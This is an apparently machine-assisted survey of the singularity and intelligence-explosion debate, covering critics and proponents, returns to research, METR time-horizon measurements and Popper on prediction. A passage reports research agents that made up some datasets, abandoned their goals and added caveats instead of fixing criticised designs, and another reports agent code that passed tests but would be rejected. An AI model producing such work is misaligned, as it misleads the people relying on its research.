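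Kurzweil replied about a week later. In the opening, which *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) reprints, he says that Allen appears not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, although Allen had adapted its title for his own. Kurzweil says he wrote the book specifically to answer critics who thought that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated. He argues that the genome contains far too little information to specify every connection in the brain separately, so the brain must repeat a small number of designs many times. That limits how complicated the brain's initial plan can be. The argument is weaker for an adult brain, which has also stored decades of learning, and even a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand.

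AI companies then trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, an approach that did not require either man to be right about the brain. People still only partly understand the inner workings of the resulting models. Of the possibilities that Allen and Greaves listed, this approach is closest to creating an equivalent from scratch, and slow progress in neuroscience did little to delay it.

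The complexity brake may still apply to AI research. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep progress steady. Countries cannot keep doubling their number of human researchers indefinitely, but proponents expect AI to multiply the research workforce much faster than that. The brake would prevent an explosion only if AI research became harder more quickly than AI increased the research effort.

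### Whether self-improvement has limits

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that there would be runaway growth in its intelligence. He wrote that we might have to program much of the improvement "painfully ourselves", in which case AI might change society less dramatically than optimists or pessimists expected.

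Some of Walsh's arguments are about loose reasoning by proponents. He argues that faster hardware does not by itself bring more intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He also sees no reason to assume that a runaway begins at the human level. Proponents answer that humans are special because they alone can design intelligent machines. Walsh objects that this assumes, without proof, that people can design a machine good enough to start the process. Most proponents in 2026 avoid this mistake because their threshold is the ability to do AI research, and companies can check whether a system has reached it.

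Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being able to do a task well is different from being able to get better at it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had made computers much better at recognising speech, but better speech recognition did not improve deep learning, and people had to make those improvements. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning, and average intelligence, as IQ tests measure it, has risen only slowly over a century.

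That was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it no longer is. Patel reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. According to Williams, METR concluded that the company's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. Walsh had seen no sign of any feedback, whereas Naam disputes its strength, estimating that it is several times too weak to sustain itself.

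Walsh's argument from diminishing returns has held up better. Early progress in AI projects has often been quick, but further improvement has then been very difficult. If a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and its redesigns add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, its intelligence will never reach 2. Modis reaches a similar conclusion from the history of other technologies.

Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. If the redesigns add 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, each gain is smaller than the last, but the total eventually passes any number. But it takes more than 12,000 redesigns to reach 10, so this would not be an explosion either unless the redesigns came extremely quickly.

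Chalmers had already suggested that this was perhaps "the most promising way" to resist his own argument. He replies that the gains don't have to keep pace for ever. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, then 49 successive gains of 10% are enough, even if returns collapse after that. Neither he nor Walsh had measurements that could settle the matter. The returns to research, r, describe their disagreement, and in 2026 the plausible values still lie on both sides of 1.

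Walsh also drew on computational complexity, the study of how the number of steps needed to solve a problem increases as the problem grows. For many problems, that number increases very quickly. Suppose a puzzle with n pieces takes 2^n steps. A computer that can perform 2^40 steps (about a trillion) in the time available can solve a puzzle with up to 40 pieces. A computer twice as fast can perform 2 × 2^40 = 2^41 steps, so it can solve a puzzle with 41 pieces. A computer about a thousand times as fast can handle 50 pieces, and one about a million times as fast can handle 60. If speed doubled every year, the largest solvable puzzle would grow by only one piece a year, even though computing power was growing exponentially.

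Some problems are much harder. If the puzzle takes 2^(n²) steps, the original computer can handle only 6 pieces, and it would have to be 512 times as fast to handle 7. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however fast the computer.

Naam applied similar reasoning to the design of AI. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes the passage in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam supposes that a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build a mind with an intelligence of 2, and that the difficulty of building a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A designer with an intelligence of 2 can do twice as much work, which produces a mind of about 2.8. That mind can build one of about 3.4, and the sequence approaches 4 without passing it. Gwern objects that this model gives every designer the same computing power, when a capable AI could obtain more. The model also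 assumes that each designer starts from nothing, although real researchers build on what their predecessors found.

A broader reply is that complexity theory often concerns the hardest cases of a problem and exact answers to them, and people rarely need either. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and every known exact method can become impractically slow as the list grows. Yet Gwern notes that researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

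Walsh anticipated this reply. He acknowledged that AI mostly relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that work well in practice, but argued that heuristics have limits, so even a superhuman AI will meet problems it cannot solve well. The same is true of people, however. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that to defeat humanity, machines would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people inherited from evolution. Complexity theory and physics both suggest that intelligence has a limit, but neither shows where it is. Walsh saw no reason to assume that human intelligence is either close to that limit or far below it.

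### Whether the evidence is good enough

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that proponents have too little evidence for their claims. An intelligence explosion requires very fast growth to continue through many generations of AI, and Thorstad sees good reasons to doubt that it would. Ideas tend to get harder to find, and one slow step can hold up a whole process. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict such extraordinary growth, and finds that the leading philosophical defences, including Chalmers's, do not meet it.

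This criticism applies to Chalmers, who supports the step from each generation of machines to the next with general reasoning and no measurements. Proponents have more data now than when Thorstad wrote, but the data come from a few years in which people still directed most of the research. They can't establish what would happen after dozens of generations of machines working by themselves. Thorstad's criticism therefore still counts heavily against the strong claim and against confident dates. It counts less against the weak claim that there is a serious chance of an explosion, which needs less evidence. Chalmers also says that even a small chance of so important an event would make it worth thinking about in advance.

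Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, goes further than Thorstad. She calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than people, because people don't know how to build such a thing either. Her colleague Olle Häggström replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever expect an invention until someone had worked out how to make it. At the start of 2026 nobody could have listed the steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and by the end of November there was one. Hattiangadi's point does help to explain why forecasts differ so much. Without a design, forecasters can't count the steps that remain, so they have to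 extrapolate from trends.

### Doubts about speed and scale

Some sceptics still deny outright that today's companies could succeed. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". Williams defends a more cautious position he calls "responsible AI scepticism".

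A responsible sceptic, in Williams's sense, does not dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete, claim that AI can't do things it already does, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall. Such a sceptic also doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. Williams thus leaves out most of the objections that AI's progress since 2023 has made outdated. He counts the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible sceptics. Pinker wrote in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", a passage that Walsh quotes with approval.

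Progress in AI has only partly answered another well-known objection. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that learning from humans "will not lead to better than human performance" (quoted by Fisher and Severini). AI has since helped to find proofs that had eluded mathematicians for more than a century. But Acemoglu was writing about cases in which there is no good information about the desired outcome, whereas a computer can check whether a mathematical proof is valid. His doubt still applies to work whose quality is hard to judge, such as management.

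Williams describes the view he doubts as three predictions about the next few years: AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, dramatically speeding up progress; this will produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every mental task; and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. He thinks the best sceptical arguments accept the direction of all three and dispute only their speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than proponents expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society more gradual. Arvind Narayanan, another of his responsible sceptics, and Sayash Kapoor take a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which classes AI with electricity and the internet.

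One of Williams's reasons for doubt is very general: "Crazy things rarely happen." As Thorstad also argued, a prediction that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years needs very strong evidence. How much this should lower our confidence depends on which past predictions we compare it with. Most predictions that the world was about to change completely have been wrong, but so have many predictions that AI would not soon pass some particular test. Williams grants that the people he doubts seem to have the better record on AI's abilities.

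He also concedes that he knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so sceptics must allow that proponents might be right. But a person can agree with proponents about where AI is heading and still be right to reject Good's prediction, because an intelligence explosion is defined by its speed.

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts numbers on this kind of doubt. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation, meaning Erdil thinks full automation is about as likely to come before 2040 as after.

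Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, for long enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he does not think the evidence justifies more. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He also thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

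Erdil's forecast would have looked bold in 2010, when Chalmers defended the argument for a singularity. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, and gave it a little over an even chance of arriving before 2100. Erdil and Kokotajlo did not think their own probabilities were very far apart. Patel reports they agreed that, on either estimate, civilisation needs a sensible plan for superintelligence.

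## Which assumptions can be tested, and whether any is inevitable

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about probabilities, and events or better data could show which of them was closer. Fisher and Severini think most of the wider dispute is different, because proponents and sceptics disagree less about AI systems than about history and how technology changes. Knowing how today's models work therefore doesn't make someone an expert on where they will lead.

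### Three questions beyond proof

Fisher and Severini name three questions that everyone in the debate has to answer, openly or by assumption, and say the answers are "not liable to scientific proof". The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could tell if they had built it. The second is how much time a prediction about technology should cover. Kurzweil extends his curve from the Big Bang to the 2040s, while Acemoglu limits his forecast of AI's effects to ten years. The third is whether technological growth will speed up, hold steady or stall.

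For this last question they describe three possible worlds. A bottleneck (B) is a problem that holds up further progress, and an innovation (I) is a new idea, put to use, that gets past one. The worlds differ in which of the two grows faster:

- Stagnation (B > I). Bottlenecks outgrow innovations, and each new innovation takes more time and effort than the last.
- Steady state (B = I). Problems may get harder, but new ideas keep pace with them.
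- Singularity (B < I). Problems probably still get harder, but each innovation makes later ones cheaper, so growth feeds on itself.

These are idealised cases, and history might move from one to another. Good's intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's accelerating returns both require the singularity world. Nobody has a unit for counting bottlenecks across all of technology, so nobody can compare the two quantities directly. Fisher and Severini suggest productivity, the output an economy gets from a given input, as perhaps the nearest substitute.

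In the essay collection that Eden co-edited, the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors made a harsher criticism. They charged believers in an intelligence explosion with fideism, meaning belief based on faith instead of argument or evidence. They found no proof from secure premises, since even Chalmers's first premise, that people will build human-level AI, is uncertain, and they found no adequate argument from evidence. They concluded that believers had no good grounds for expecting the singularity, but did not claim that it would never come. Vinge replied in the same volume that such proof is rarely available for future engineering. He recommended drawing up several scenarios and watching for signs of each.

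The charge of faith still applies to the strong claim, and Fisher and Severini make a similar charge against it. The charge applies less to the weak claim than it did in 2012, because researchers have begun to collect the kind of evidence Vinge had in mind.

### What researchers can now measure

Eden thought the debate could become scientific if people argued about careful hypotheses instead of "pulp" singularities, his term for film plots in which hostile robots rise up against humanity. He complained that critics often attack these plots and attribute them to researchers who reject them. Careful authors name something that accelerates and say what they expect to follow. The danger they describe comes from machines that are indifferent to people. Eden concluded in 2016 that the debate on these hypotheses had "barely begun".

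Eden's open questions included whether anyone could prove that AI was becoming more intelligent. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a universal measure of intelligence, which scores any agent, human or machine, by how well it solves the problems it is likely to meet in its environment. Eden found the theory encouraging but of little practical help so far, because it depends on a measure of difficulty that is hard, perhaps impossible, to calculate. In 2026, researchers mostly test particular abilities instead.

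People on both sides now treat much of the argument as empirical. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who expect institutions to change more slowly than AI, announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will, among other things, "empirically test claims" about recursive self-improvement. On the other side, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports its forecast with previously unpublished company data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI say that experts disagree mainly because the evidence is weak.

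Part of Fisher and Severini's question about non-biological intelligence can now be measured. Nobody has found a test for genuine understanding, but an intelligence explosion needs only machines that can do a researcher's job, and experts can judge that. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed such a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and further credit for experiments. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

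The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A second run of one question using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

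Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But other researchers can repeat the test with newer models. Sceptics would lose one of their best current arguments if experts began to accept such papers regularly, and proponents would need an explanation if several more generations of models failed in the same way.

Part of the question about the path of technology can now be measured too, at least for AI software. Once AI does all the research, the returns to research, r, play much the same role as the comparison between bottlenecks and innovations. In Chan and colleagues' model, β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality raises its growth rate by about 41% when r is 1.5, leaves it unchanged when r is 1, and cuts it by about 29% when r is 0.5. Fisher and Severini were writing about all technology over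 the long run, so a value of r for AI software would answer only a small part of their question, but Good's prediction depends on that part.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to narrow the range. One would give groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and count the improvements each group finds. If those with little computing power found few, adding millions of AI researchers would help less than proponents expect. They roughly estimate that computing power may account for about two-thirds of research inputs. In one simple model, a fixed supply would then cut their estimates of r to a third of their value, putting the central estimates below 1. They also propose measuring how much recent progress came from better data. If most of it did, they might think an explosion less likely. They don't expect experiments to settle everything, because very few organisations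 can afford tests at the largest scale.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds another quantity to track, the time AI takes to produce its successor. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if this generation time falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. Growth is then faster than exponential, but the total time has no limit, so capability is finite at every date. A model builder could mistake the early stages of this pattern for a true singularity, but a record of generation times would help to distinguish the two.

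The question about time frames has changed least. Researchers can score dated forecasts and see whether they get worse as they reach further ahead, but there is only one history of technology and one universe, so they can't check a long-term trend against a second case. The question matters less than it did, because a proponent who expects companies to automate AI research in 2027 doesn't have to rely on a trend going back to the Big Bang.

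Fisher and Severini's thesis therefore holds for the strong claim and for very long-range forecasts, but it overstates the case against narrower ones. "Proof" is also a high standard, since few forecasts of any kind can be proved, and evidence can make a forecast much more or less credible without proving or disproving it.

Most people who want to answer an empirical question may lack access to the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Anthropic has turned part of the assumption into a criterion by setting a threshold at which AI has doubled the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI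 research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### A test for each assumption

The five assumptions behind a runaway transformation differ in how soon evidence could count against them.

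| Assumption | What researchers could observe | What would count against it | Could that result come before a singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can match human researchers | Whether experts accept AI's answers to open research questions | Several new generations of models fail in the same ways, with ample time and money | Yes, but a later model might still succeed |
| Progress keeps its pace | Results on fixed tests, and the supply of chips, electricity, data and money | Gains shrink over several generations while spending rises | Yes, though a brief pause can look like a lasting slowdown |
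| Self-improvement feeds on itself | The value of r, the need for computing power, and the time between generations | r is clearly below 1 when computing power is fixed, or generation times stop falling | Partly, because people still direct the research and r may change when they don't |
| Capability changes the world | Productivity, scientific results and the use of AI at work | AI that outperforms experts is in wide use for years, and growth stays ordinary | Only partly, because the full test needs AI that doesn't exist yet |
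| Nobody stops the process | Laws, treaties, company decisions and investment | Governments or companies halt the work, or slow it for long enough, and others can verify it | Yes, at any time |

A result against one assumption would not refute every version of the singularity. For example, a low r would count against Good's intelligence explosion but not Kurzweil's acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus has devised tests of AI's effect on the world that use ordinary economic statistics.

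The best evidence on whether self-improvement compounds would come from AI systems that already do nearly all the research. If r were well above 1, that evidence might arrive only months before the event it was supposed to predict. Early measurements are less reliable but leave more time to act on them.

### Why no measurement can show inevitability

Any of these results would make a singularity more or less likely, but none could make it certain. If each of the five assumptions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. If better evidence raised each figure to 99%, the total would be about 95%, which would be an excellent case for the weak claim but would not prove the strong one.

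Measurements also cannot show that an event was inevitable, because they record only what happened. An inevitable event would have happened whatever people did, and nobody can rerun the century with different governments, companies and investors to check.

Karl Popper made a more general argument of this kind against historicism, the belief that history develops by necessity towards a fixed end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his distinction between a law and a trend. Under a scientific law, a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A trend belongs to a particular stretch of history and can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper gave "technical progress" as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law. Moore's law is a trend, despite its name, and so is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns unless someone can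 show why it must hold.

Popper knew that scientists can sometimes predict an event unconditionally, as astronomers do with eclipses. Astronomers can do this because they know the laws of motion and the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Most scientific predictions are conditional and have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". The weak claim has this form, but someone who says unconditionally that the singularity is coming makes what Popper called a prophecy.

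Popper also argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. A singularity would depend on many discoveries that nobody has made. The argument is weaker than it first seems because, as Häggström's reply to Hattiangadi shows, people can reasonably expect someone to solve a problem even when they don't know the solution. Popper gives good reasons to distrust certainty and detail in forecasts, but he accepted that trends exist and that observing them can be useful.

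Some early readers of Popper wondered whether anyone held the view he attacked. The reviewer in *Historical Laws* (1959) often asked "who has actually maintained" it, and often could not tell. Kurzweil comes close when he calls the singularity our destiny. So does Altman, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable", according to Fisher and Severini. They find the same idea in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. He gives ordinary causes such as demand and falling costs, but he also writes as if technology had a logic of its own, which obscures the role of the people who decide what to fund and build.

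Many proponents who gave evidence in 2026 rejected inevitability. Anthropic, which is trying to build such systems, writes that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company wants AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that this would probably end very badly. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also says that "the labs could choose to stop", that others could stop them, or that the estimates could be wrong.

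Eden was less hopeful about stopping. He thought a ban would drive the work underground, and that any system of control would have to cover the whole world and overcome the military interests of states and the commercial interests of companies. These are good reasons to think a halt would be difficult, but they apply less well to research that needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, than to the independent programmers Eden had in mind. Nobody has shown that a halt is impossible in either case, as the strong claim requires.

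### How belief can drive the race

Unlike a prediction about an eclipse, a prediction about technology can affect whether it comes true, because it can change what people do. A company that is sure its rivals will build superintelligence has little reason to hold back, since it would only lose its lead. It spends more and moves faster. Its rivals notice, become surer that the race is real, and do the same. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

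Governments can reason in the same way. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026) criticises the speech in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. A country that expects one winner to take everything has the same motive to hurry, although Trump did not say that anyone was bound to succeed.

Companies may also gain from the belief. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Their interest in saying so is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't make them wrong. Some people who don't profit from the belief also hold it. Kapoor and colleagues were surprised to find that some of the industry's strongest critics agree with many AI chief executives that superintelligence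 would overcome every obstacle in society.

Belief in a coming singularity attracts money, staff and chips, which help sustain the pace of progress, and it discourages people from stopping AI development. But it doesn't make later improvements easier to find, so it can't start an intelligence explosion if returns to research are too low. An outcome that depends on what people believe isn't inevitable, because they can change their minds.

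Predictions about AI can affect its progress, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. If AI improves quickly for several years, the trend may be robust, or it may have continued because investors expected it to and funded it. If investors then lose confidence, progress should continue in the first case and slow in the second. A prediction can also defeat itself, if a warning frightens governments into slowing the work. A proponent whose forecast failed for that reason might still have been right about the technology.

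### Predictions that cannot fail

If someone predicts that a singularity will happen eventually but gives no date, no year that passes without one counts against the prediction. The claim that a singularity will never happen could be refuted by a single one, but it can't be confirmed by waiting. Adding a date makes both claims testable. If a proponent says that a singularity will come by the end of 2045 and a sceptic says that it won't, it will be clear by January 1, 2046 which of them was wrong, provided they have agreed on what counts as a singularity.

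Kurzweil and Modis have argued for years about whether progress is exponential or will follow an S-curve. Kurzweil maintains that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. Unless one of them names a date for the levelling off, each new year of growth fits both accounts.

Proponents can also protect a prediction by making it easier to fulfil. If "singularity" means only that AI produces some results that people could not, then it has arrived and the prediction was correct. But that gives no evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will follow, which is what most listeners want to know.

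Sceptics can raise the standard for intelligence each time AI meets it. Eden describes how experts once doubted that computers would master chess, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or recognise images reliably. Once computers had done these things, people stopped regarding them as signs of intelligence, and critics described each advance as a minor application of existing technology. The critics were sometimes right. A chess program can beat every human and be useless at anything else, so chess is a poor test of general ability. It is reasonable for sceptics to drop a test when a result shows them that it is a poor one. But if they replace every test that AI passes and never say in advance what would be enough, no result can refute their scepticism, just as no result can refute a prediction without a date.

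A definition can have the same effect. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* quotes the "normal technology" school's argument that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. People with AI can always hand it a task, so they should never do worse than the AI alone, at least if they know when to leave it to work. On this definition, AI could never count as superintelligent, however much it improved. The argument may be a fair comment on the word "intelligence", but it can't be used to predict whether AI will soon do research faster than every human laboratory.

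Narayanan, who belongs to that school, has also made a testable prediction. He expects no sudden jump even if AI automates every task in most cognitive jobs, because people will still have to do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify in advance. He would be wrong if AI came to do all the specified tasks in AI research and progress then sped up tenfold. He adds, however, that real scientific progress, unlike productivity, becomes clear only in retrospect. If so, the two sides would have to choose their measure of progress before the tasks are automated. Otherwise, either side could respond to an unfavourable result by saying that it is too early to judge.

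## Whether progress keeps its pace: exponential curves and S-curves

No real process grows forever, so the question is how long AI progress will keep its pace. Kurzweil and Modis have reached different answers from some of the same data.

In a 2002 paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis collected lists by scientists and reference works of the most important events in history, from the Big Bang to the internet. The gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades as the lists approach the present. Modis took shorter gaps to mean faster change and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve. He preferred the S-curve, which puts the present near the midpoint, where change is fastest, and implies that the gaps will soon start to get longer. Kurzweil used Modis's data in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that change keeps accelerating.

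The lists are weak evidence for either view. People know recent history in more detail than ancient history, so the events they choose would probably cluster near the present even if change had been steady.

Modis also forecast a measurable quantity, internet use, which he expected to level off near 72% of the population. That ceiling was too low. Internet use has since passed it worldwide and in the United States, where more than nine in ten adults are online. Modis was right that growth would follow some kind of S-curve, but this was never in doubt, because no more than 100% of people can use the internet.

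### Why early data cannot decide

Suppose two quantities both start at 1% of some ceiling. One grows exponentially, and n counts the number of times it has doubled. The other follows the standard S-curve, the logistic, with the same initial growth. As percentages of the ceiling, they are:

exponential = 2^n

S-curve = 100 × 2^n / (99 + 2^n)

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | S-curve |
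|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 16% | 14% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% |
| 6 | 64% | 39% |
| 7 | 128% | 56% |

After three doublings, the exponential and the S-curve differ by half a percentage point, which a measurement error of 7% would hide. After six, the exponential is more than one and a half times as high as the S-curve, and after seven it has passed the S-curve's ceiling.

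Forecasters have a harder problem because they don't know where the ceiling is. If it were ten times as high, the S-curve would stand at 7.9 after three doublings instead of 7.5. Readings of 7.5, 7.9 and 8 would therefore imply a low ceiling, a high ceiling and no ceiling, respectively. METR, which publishes the best-known measurements of AI progress, gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to them. When only the early part of the curve is visible, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", as METR writes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

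Growth on an S-curve slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the quantity grows 10% more slowly than it would on the exponential, and at half the ceiling it grows half as fast. Researchers can therefore look for signs of an approaching ceiling by checking whether doublings take longer and longer. In AI, they have recently found that doublings are taking less time.

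### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated reliability. The tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

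The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

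From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months, a pace *METR Time Horizons* describes as roughly tenfold a year. Even people who study the trend professionally have underestimated it. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, said the forecasts for software already looked much too conservative.

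METR updated the test on November 20, 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports rapid improvement as its main result and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Neither the older measurements nor the newer ones show the time horizon levelling off.

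The horizons of the best models are very uncertain, though. When METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of those, and the rest were estimates. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. In the worked example, the exponential and the S-curve differ by a factor of only 1.6 after six doublings. A slowdown could therefore begin some time before anyone could detect it in measurements this noisy.

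The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too. METR also says the trend is somewhat sensitive to its choice of tasks.

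### Clear tasks and ordinary work

Most of METR's older tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, which most jobs lack. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, since an experienced employee would already know the project. Bad work can also score well. METR's *Notes* include a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' changes that passed the software's automatic tests.

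The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Judgement is hard to improve through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, because a computer can't easily check whether a judgement is good.

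*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with AI's performance in real research at OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated each model's METR horizon at 80% reliability from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

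A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed the same size and the recent pace continued, real work would reach any given horizon only about a year and a half after the benchmark did. METR's follow-up research gives some support to the idea of a constant gap, because it found similar exponential trends in several other fields, with horizons of very different lengths. But Naam finds the gap widening, since the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

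A few months of data from one company can't establish a lasting difference in growth rates. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks in the company data may be impossible. If one task in four were impossible, for instance because the necessary data did not exist, no AI could succeed at 80% of them. Still, the figures are a good reason not to convert a benchmark horizon directly into a forecast about research.

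### How well AI predicts text

OpenAI has published a measure of progress that doesn't depend on choosing tasks. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the main phase of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average the results. This average is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, while a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47%.

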